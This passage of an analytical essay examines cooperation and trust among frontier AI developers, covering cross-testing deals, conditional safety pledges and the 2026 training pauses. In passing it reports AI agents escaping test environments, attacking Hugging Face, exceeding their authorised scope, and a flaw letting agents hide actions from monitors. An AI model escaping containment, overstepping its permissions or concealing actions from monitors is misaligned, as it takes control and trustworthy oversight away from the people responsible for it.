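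### Whether the two companies wanted to do it again

OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and wrote that it was critical for AI companies to "hold each other accountable". Bowman and colleagues were pleased with the precedent but expected such exercises to be a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They wrote that close coordination takes a lot of organising and that testers are often unfamiliar with the other company's models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use might work better on a large scale, and Anthropic has published several, including SHADE-Arena.

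Publishing test materials also requires less trust. A company that releases a good test for sabotage helps all its rivals, including careless ones, without giving them access to its own models. However, outsiders can run the test only on models they can already access, with the filters on.

Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, wanted joint work to become "something that happens more regularly", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. He hoped OpenAI's safety researchers would keep their access to Claude. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said Anthropic's decision to end another OpenAI team's access was unrelated to the joint exercise. He expected competition to stay fierce while the safety teams tried to work together. The companies have not published a second joint exercise.

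### The testing agreement that the companies dropped

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to arrange tests of each other's models earlier in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published on 21 September 2026, presents this as an idea from the recent past that might help OpenAI as it rethinks its safety strategy. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the article, gives the clearest account of the terms. The two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each would promise not to keep the other's data.

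News outlets disagreed about whether the talks were still going on. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* both described a live negotiation. The past-tense headline in The Information suggests the talks had ended. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", a phrase he took from a podcast's summary of the reporting.

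Ehsan offers three possible explanations. None of them comes from anyone who took part in the talks.

The first is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, anyone the model later harms can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, said "the liability … would be enormous". A company's lawyers might therefore prefer that it never received the warning. But this argument applies best to tests before release, and the proposed agreement covered only models already on sale. A warning about a model on sale would still be awkward, because the company would have to fix the fault or explain why it hadn't.

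Ehsan also suggests that the companies feared distillation, and a promise to delete data is hard to check from outside. But any customer can collect a model's answers, and the two companies' reports on their 2025 tests mention no clause about keeping data. The fear might still have grown by early 2026, when Anthropic made its accusations against the Chinese companies.

The third explanation is that companies want to protect trade secrets, since a rival that probes a model learns where its safeguards fail. This would be a serious objection if testers could inspect the model's internals or its training. Testers using a commercial model through an API would learn little that determined customers couldn't discover, except where the company had switched off its filters.

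The talks may have coincided with the quarrels over advertising and the Pentagon, or a busy safety team may have had more urgent work, but no public evidence links the collapse to either. The terms were at least as protective as the arrangement that had worked in 2025, so a sudden loss of trust isn't the only explanation. Writing the arrangement into a contract may itself have caused trouble, because lawyers then had to decide who would be responsible if something went wrong.

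The idea gained support after the deal had apparently fallen through. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, so it would benefit if each caught the other's mistakes. Musk's support is more interesting because his company competes with both. Neither man is reported to have offered his own company's models for testing.

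There has been no public sign since September that the two companies have revived the agreement. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that developers were still doing much of the safety testing internally. OpenAI opened its internal models to outsiders that month, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names only independent evaluators and no rival developers.

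### The Frontier Model Forum

The main standing channel for sharing safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats involving those models, and capabilities that could endanger the public. At that point, neither xAI nor Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were members.

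The public outline of the agreement doesn't make clear whether a member must report a serious flaw or is only allowed to. This matters for trust because, if reporting is optional, a company that hears nothing from a rival can't tell whether the rival has found nothing or is keeping quiet.

The best-documented exchange concerns distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to extract answers from their models in breach of their terms of service. Even this account relies on unnamed people familiar with the work. There is no public record of how many other warnings members have exchanged, or of whether any warning led a company to change or delay a model.

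Sharing information about copying requires very little trust, because a company loses almost nothing if others don't share tips in return. One danger is that a member might share tips to disguise its own copying. This is a real concern given Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distill each other's models.

This cooperation also has more to do with commerce than with preventing disasters. Copying can affect safety, because a company that copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards. But members would have good reason to prevent copying even if they cared only about profit, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share a warning that cost them a sale.

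Warning rivals about a dangerous weakness is a harder test of cooperation, because a company that keeps quiet can fix its own model first and let its rivals be embarrassed. Such warnings would probably have to stay secret until the companies had fixed the flaw, and perhaps afterwards, so the lack of public examples doesn't mean that none have been given.

### Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

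OpenAI revealed another channel on 15 September 2026, when Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal and Deccan Chronicle, 2026). If "several weeks" is accurate, the work began before Amodei's call to slow down, published on 12 September. It may have been a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, but Lehane's remarks don't establish that.

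Lehane described contact between the companies, not a signed agreement. The headline of Kitson (2026), *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, goes further than what Lehane said. He compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. But a regulator decides whether an aircraft may fly, so manufacturers don't have to take one another's word that a design is safe. AI developers would rely on each other much more. Lehane also said the companies didn't need an antitrust exemption, although a Senate bill would provide a limited one for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage.

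Later in September, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies were planning their own safety standards body. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It will apparently be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body would take the companies from sharing information to common standards. Without a government behind it, it would need its own way to punish a member that cheated, and each member would have to trust the others not to leave when the rules became inconvenient.

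### How much trust these exercises needed

Only the planned standards body would go beyond the first two forms of cooperation, sharing information and testing each other's models.

| Exercise | What a company put at risk | Form of cooperation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | Embarrassing findings about models already on sale | Joint testing, with limited access | Completed; no second round published |
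| OpenAI–Anthropic testing agreement, 2026 | Much the same, with a promise to keep no data | Joint testing, with limited access | Dropped before any tests; no known revival |
| Forum's work on distillation | Details of how a company detects copying | Sharing information | Under way in April 2026 |
| Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Not public | Probably sharing information | Under way in September 2026 |
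| Planned standards body | Delays and costs at each launch, if the standards are strict | Common standards | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

A developer that intended to race could have taken part in the 2025 tests without giving up much, so taking part was a weak signal of good intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic might send a stronger signal by each letting the other test one unreleased model for a week, which would still be a small enough risk for a careful company to take. The 2026 talks failed even though they aimed only for roughly the same stakes as in 2025, with a contract added.

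The agreement may have collapsed for reasons unrelated to trust. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models once, in the summer of 2025, and had not completed another round by December 2026, although both had become more worried about the dangers. That exchange gave each company only one chance to see the other keep its word, and it covered models that both have since replaced.

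## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Several frontier developers' published policies on handling dangerous models contain clauses about competitors. A company in an assurance game would promise to hold back if the others do. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards if others relax theirs is harder to interpret, because both a careful company that feared exploitation and a company looking for an excuse would want one.

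### OpenAI's Charter and Preparedness Framework

The most generous promise is in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance" of the rival succeeding within two years.

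This clause doesn't require the rival to hold back. OpenAI would leave the race, which reduces the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model because fewer teams remain and the leader probably has a longer lead to use for safety. But OpenAI alone would decide whether the rival was ahead and careful enough to deserve help, and few companies would readily admit either about a competitor.

The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but its current status is unclear. In April 2026 the company published new principles that don't mention stepping aside. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a 180-degree shift and argues that the new text implies OpenAI will put staying competitive first if it has to. The omission doesn't repeal the promise, but a rival would be unwise to count on it.

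OpenAI's other clause works in the opposite direction. The Preparedness Framework is its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

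The last condition, that a company must stay more careful than its rival, matters most. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and two companies with this clause both start at 90. If one drops to 60, the other may drop as far as 61. The first company then can't use its own clause to go lower, because it is already the less careful of the two. The decline stops there, provided both companies follow the clause and can measure each other's safeguards. The clause might even deter a careless rival slightly, since it would gain less by cutting its safeguards.

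However, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the safety staff's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A framework that demands little also gives a company less reason to use an escape clause.

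### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Anthropic dropped the pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, on 24 February 2026.

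Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the earlier matrix, the old pledge was a promise to accept the payoff of 0 that a company gets for being careful when its rival is not.

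Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do rather than in response to anything a particular rival had done. This is one of the clearest published signs that a developer has little trust in the others.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might give up key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But he accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. If he is right about the earlier wording, the pledge was always partly conditional and the 2026 version made this plain.

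Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their initial reaction to the policy was "rather negative". They also note that Anthropic didn't weaken any protection already in place. It turned some future protections, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

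Others doubted that there had been much to lose. In the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people argued over a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Likewise, a rival that had never relied on the pledge would have had little reason to trust Anthropic less when Anthropic dropped it. But a rival that had relied on it lost something valuable, because it had been able to expect Anthropic to hold back without having to convince Anthropic of its own good intentions.

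### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to the new policy sets out commitments related to competitors in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models able to replace Anthropic's researchers or to double the pace of AI progress. The third applies regardless of what the models can do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Trust in rivals needed |
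|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead | None, since nobody is close enough to exploit the delay |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, delaying if necessary | A lot |
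| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Very little |

The second commitment is what a company in an assurance game would offer. But the first two commitments leave a gap, because Anthropic promises no delay if it has close rivals and even one of them is careless. Anthropic was probably in this gap in late 2026, when OpenAI's best public model was level with its own and no outsider could have shown that every close competitor was careful.

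The word "every" in Anthropic's condition matters a lot to a rival deciding how much to rely on Anthropic. Suppose a company has five close rivals, including Anthropic, which is 95% likely to keep whatever it promises. The other four are each 90% likely to hold back, independently of each other. If a single careless rival would spoil the arrangement for the company, Anthropic's condition makes no difference, because the chance that all five hold back is 62% either way. If the company could tolerate one careless rival, it would need at least four of the five to hold back. The chance of that would be 93% if Anthropic's promise were unconditional. With the condition, Anthropic would stop holding back as soon as one of the others did, and the chance would fall to 66%, just short of the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example.

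A second problem would arise if every developer adopted the same clause. Each would delay once it had strong evidence that the others were careful, but none would have to provide that evidence first. All of them could keep their word whether they raced or took care, so the clause would leave the same two outcomes as an assurance game without promises. The companies could avoid the race if each instead promised to delay once the others had signed an equivalent promise, because signing would bind no company until all had signed.

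Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a harsher version of this criticism, calling Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if its rivals did "a pledge that never has to be kept". The criticism assumes that at least one rival will always refuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, partly answers it by adding that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations that the three commitments don't cover. This doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, but in November it postponed a training run by at least six weeks without making the delay depend on any rival, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

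Amodei went further in his November essay, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He attached no condition about competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's argument that the world could be less safe if a careful developer paused alone. A rival would have to guess which of the two Anthropic would follow in a crisis.

### Who decides when a promise applies

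The first two commitments matter only once a developer has a highly capable model or is about to have one, a threshold that Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it added that progress must actually speed up, so AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold.

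On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones. A company looking for an escape would have had little reason to rely on expectations, since it could have waited for more evidence. But the filing doesn't identify the future models or when they will arrive. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. Rivals therefore can't tell whether either of the first two commitments has taken effect.

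Competitors can't check the decision for themselves. METR saw the full version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR couldn't publish all its evidence because Anthropic had removed details that might help other developers go faster. Competition is why Anthropic made its promise conditional, and it also leads Anthropic to withhold the evidence competitors would need to rely on that promise.

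### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This gives Google more freedom than OpenAI's clause gave OpenAI, because Google didn't promise to stay more careful than its rivals. Hassabis appears to have similar doubts about acting alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that he and Amodei had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

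Meta's February 2025 framework takes rivals into account less directly. Its strictest limits depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so they might not apply if a competitor had already released a model that could help with the same attack. Meta could argue that holding back would then prevent little harm. But if every developer reasoned this way, the first careless release would loosen the limits for all of them.

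xAI relied mainly on test scores in its framework of August 2025, including a ceiling on how often its models may lie under pressure. Limits of this kind don't move when a rival relaxes, so in principle they are easier for others to predict. Their value depends on whether xAI chose demanding limits and whether it keeps to them.

### Whether the companies kept earlier promises

A rival deciding how far to trust these clauses would look at how well the companies had kept earlier promises. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting models from theft, the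 average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure openness as much as conduct, since a company with excellent security would get no credit if it disclosed nothing about it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the five leading American developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Most of the signatories published a framework, but xAI produced only a draft in time and finished it six months later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, which shows that the promises were weak but not that the companies broke them.

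The second Seoul promise has fared worse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or dropped the limits at which they would stop development, according to the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun. The institute feared that this would push other companies to lower their standards too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said companies were backing away from their promise to release new systems only with adequate safety measures.

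The finding comes from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose summer 2026 edition was still the latest in early December. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that no company got an A in any category. xAI didn't answer the survey, so it may have lost marks for practices it never described. The grades also cover more than promises, so a company that promised little and kept those promises would still score badly.

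Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow because it publishes a list of changes to its policy. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its stricter security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, with the launch of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard addressed didn't call for protection against insiders, but the timing suggests that the company adjusted the requirement to what it could deliver.

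Anthropic has kept other promises. It applied the stricter standard to Claude Opus 4, although it wasn't certain that the model was dangerous enough to require it. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. The company judged its own success on this system, and no rival stood to gain from the work.

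Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, argued publicly in October about how to judge this record. Mowshowitz reproduces their lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's includes the dropped pledge and a second, weaker safety policy with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei's includes delaying the Mythos model, blocking many legitimate biology questions and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei's examples mostly show Anthropic giving up product revenue. A rival considering a joint slowdown would care more about whether Anthropic gives up research speed, and most of Calvin's examples concern that.

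The companies have usually changed these policies publicly. If a developer always announces that it is withdrawing a promise before it acts, its rivals learn of the change at once, and in the repeated games, faster detection reduces the trust they need. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which could leave rivals with no advance warning. A rival that had already delayed a model for two months because of an Anthropic safety promise would then find out too late to recover that time.

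## The slowdown proposals of 2026 and how rivals responded

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some work on their most capable models, and their leaders urged the rest of the industry to slow down with them. These months offer the best evidence so far on whether a developer will reciprocate when it sees a rival hold back. A company's restraint counts as reciprocity only if the company could see a rival hold back first and would not have held back anyway.

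The sequence began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees of frontier developers | Published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Announced that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks |
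| 12 September | Amodei | Called for a slower pace and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators |
| 12 September | Altman and Musk | Endorsed the call; Altman promised evaluators too |
| Mid-September | Zuckerberg | Rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports |
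| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Released four Gemini 4 models |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining its next model |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 19 November | Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Published sensitive training figures and proposed common limits |
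| 30 November | Amodei | Explained the pretraining delay and proposed a law |
| 30 November, hours later | Altman and Brockman | Called for limits on superintelligence |

Hassabis's plan for a body to test models before release was not a reply to Amodei, since Tech Trenches dates it to July.

### What the employees asked for

Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter with the pauses that followed, although the signatories hadn't asked for any. Mowshowitz points out that they wanted the government to prepare tools for slowing AI development later and did not call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The endorsements committed them to almost nothing, because the signatories had made no requests of the companies themselves.

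The letter gave each company evidence that some people at its rivals cared about the danger. More than a thousand employees, including Anthropic's co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, said publicly that they wanted the option of slowing down together. But employees don't set release dates, and Meta's signatories did not stop Zuckerberg from rejecting a joint slowdown.

### Rivals heard about most pauses late

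A company can respond to a rival's pause only if it knows the rival has paused. OpenAI announced its August pause two weeks after it began. Anthropic was the second company to announce a pause, but it may not have been the second to stop. If its pause of "several weeks" lasted at least three and was over by 31 August, it began by 10 August, eight days before OpenAI announced its own. The two companies could have told each other privately, and by mid-September OpenAI was describing several weeks of joint safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

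The public learned of OpenAI's September pause while it was still going on, but learned that it had ended only about three weeks afterwards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. In between, a rival that relied on public statements could have believed that OpenAI's most capable models were still on hold. A careful company might have extended its own delay as a result, and a company looking to exploit the pause might have rushed to do so after it had ended.

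Anthropic first disclosed its pretraining delay on 26 October, when it listed the delay in its prospectus among the risks to investors. Amodei presented it as an act of restraint on 30 November, after that month's launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and said it would last at least until January. It was therefore the only act of restraint in this period that rivals could still respond to in December while it was under way.

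### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI paused parts of its training for 14 days in the summer and 11 days in September. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it used the second pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before restarting.

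OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has published no estimate of that cost, and some of the work would have been necessary anyway, because a company whose agents can reach the live internet against its wishes has strong reasons to stop them, even if it cares only about its own liability. Outsiders also can't be sure how well the repairs worked. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

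Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a clearer commercial loss. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so it probably lost a few weeks of sales. It also avoided selling a product that could exceed its users' limits, which Zuckerberg would call ordinary self-interest.

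In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of log-perplexity across the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. According to *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), the figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest GPT-6 models. The chart also showed the gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

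OpenAI could end a pause, but it cannot take this disclosure back. However, a company that is ahead may also enjoy showing its lead. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. They also depend on the test data and on how each developer splits text into pieces. The earlier race models suggest that the disclosure would make the industry safer only if the developers then matched each other's pace.

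Pachocki proposed to the other developers that nobody should cross agreed limits until people could monitor AI behaviour well enough. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he left open what the milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it. He also left open where the first limit would lie, which would determine which developers it held back. A limit that OpenAI's next model was about to reach would bind OpenAI first, whereas one set well beyond that model would barely restrict the company for now.

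### What Anthropic gave up, and the exceptions

In August Anthropic paused some training after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, according to Nolan.

Anthropic's larger sacrifice was the pretraining delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic put off the start by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead at stake is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. But pretraining is only one stage of building a model, and Anthropic might recover some of the time later, so a six-week delay might set it back by less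 than six weeks.

The delay leaves a good deal of Anthropic's work untouched:

- It applies to one future base model. Anthropic can keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.
- It didn't stop launches. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models followed on 9 November. Anthropic has since held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
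- A separate rule keeps each new frontier model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days. Safety, security and alignment research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what belongs in that category.

This is consistent with Amodei's September proposal, which said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But it limits what a rival can conclude from the delay. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would take in evaluators on its own but wanted any further pacing to be industry-wide. The prospectus also disclosed the delay, which Anthropic had chosen alone, and explained it as protection against the theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Five weeks later Amodei described the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier" and gave better alignment as a second main reason.

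### Four explanations for each act

A company that holds back may be responding to a rival's restraint, reacting to its own incidents, giving in to staff and lawmakers, or waiting for a time that suits its business.

| Act | Rival's restraint | Own incidents | Staff and lawmakers | Commercial timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Unlikely: no rival had announced a pause | Strong | Possible: it followed the letter | Weak |
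| Anthropic's August pause | Possible only through private contact, if it began by 10 August | Strong | Possible | Weak |
| Altman's promise of evaluators | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| OpenAI's September pause | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Possible | Amodei denies it | Possible | Mixed |
| OpenAI's training figures | Possible | Weak | Some | Possible |
| Statements of 30 November | Weak | Some | Strong | Possible |

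The companies' own incidents best explain the pauses. OpenAI paused twice, each time after its agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. Anthropic's August pause also followed incidents involving its own models. Google announced no pause, and no similar incident there is widely known. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter, but added that next time developers should act before any "absurd loss of control events".

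The pretraining delay fits this explanation less well. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused it, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. But NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that four of its models had escaped test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Amodei's denial leaves open whether these episodes persuaded Anthropic to set a higher standard for its next model.

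Amodei also argued in September that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A company that did so could take more care in response to a rival's accident without trusting its competitors more.

A rival's restraint best explains Altman's promise of embedded evaluators, which he made the same day Amodei made his. But the promise may have required little more of OpenAI than it was already doing. OpenAI had already brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine the July attack, and METR had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay.

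OpenAI's pauses may also have contributed to Anthropic's pretraining delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems as Anthropic was now giving up, and that Chinese developers were falling behind because distillation had become harder. If he is right, Anthropic had less to lose from slowing down. This would be a limited form of reciprocity, because OpenAI's problems would have given Anthropic room to wait but no reason to expect OpenAI to wait in future.

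Staff and lawmakers may have influenced the August pauses, which both companies announced within five weeks of the letter, though the incidents would probably have been enough. Politics is a better explanation for the statements of 30 November. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern had made safety legislation more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to describe the one it would like. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October, before the vote. Another commenter on the StanislavKrym post, Heather A. Cam, noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats. This could equally be a coincidence, since Anthropic planned the delay around a run due to start in November.

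Tech Trenches favours commercial timing as the explanation, arguing that Anthropic has disclosed dangers or delays close to product launches or financing events all year. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic releases models so often. If the twelve models that Amar Ujala counted came out on eight separate days, up to half of the days from January to November fell within ten days of a launch. Including financing events would raise that share further.

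The order of disclosure doesn't clearly support this explanation either. Anthropic told investors about the delay before they bought shares, and warned that such measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. If it had wanted to use the delay to sell its shares, it would more naturally have promoted it before the listing than 11 days afterwards. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% during trading on 30 November, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, and index funds had to buy them that day because the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether investors thought the delay would be expensive.

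OpenAI's proposal drew the same suspicion. 苏 reports that critics thought the company wanted common limits to buy time. That motive would make sense if OpenAI were falling behind, but its best public model was level with Anthropic's, and Pachocki's chart showed a stronger one on the way.

### Whether the pretraining delay is a costly signal

A developer that planned to defect might not accept a six-week delay in a close race, but three features of Anthropic's delay weaken it as a signal.

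The part of the delay spent on security protects Anthropic itself. Anyone who stole its model weights would have a copy of its most valuable product, so even a ruthless company would pay for better security. The time spent on alignment is stronger evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but nobody outside the company knows how the six weeks are divided between security and alignment.

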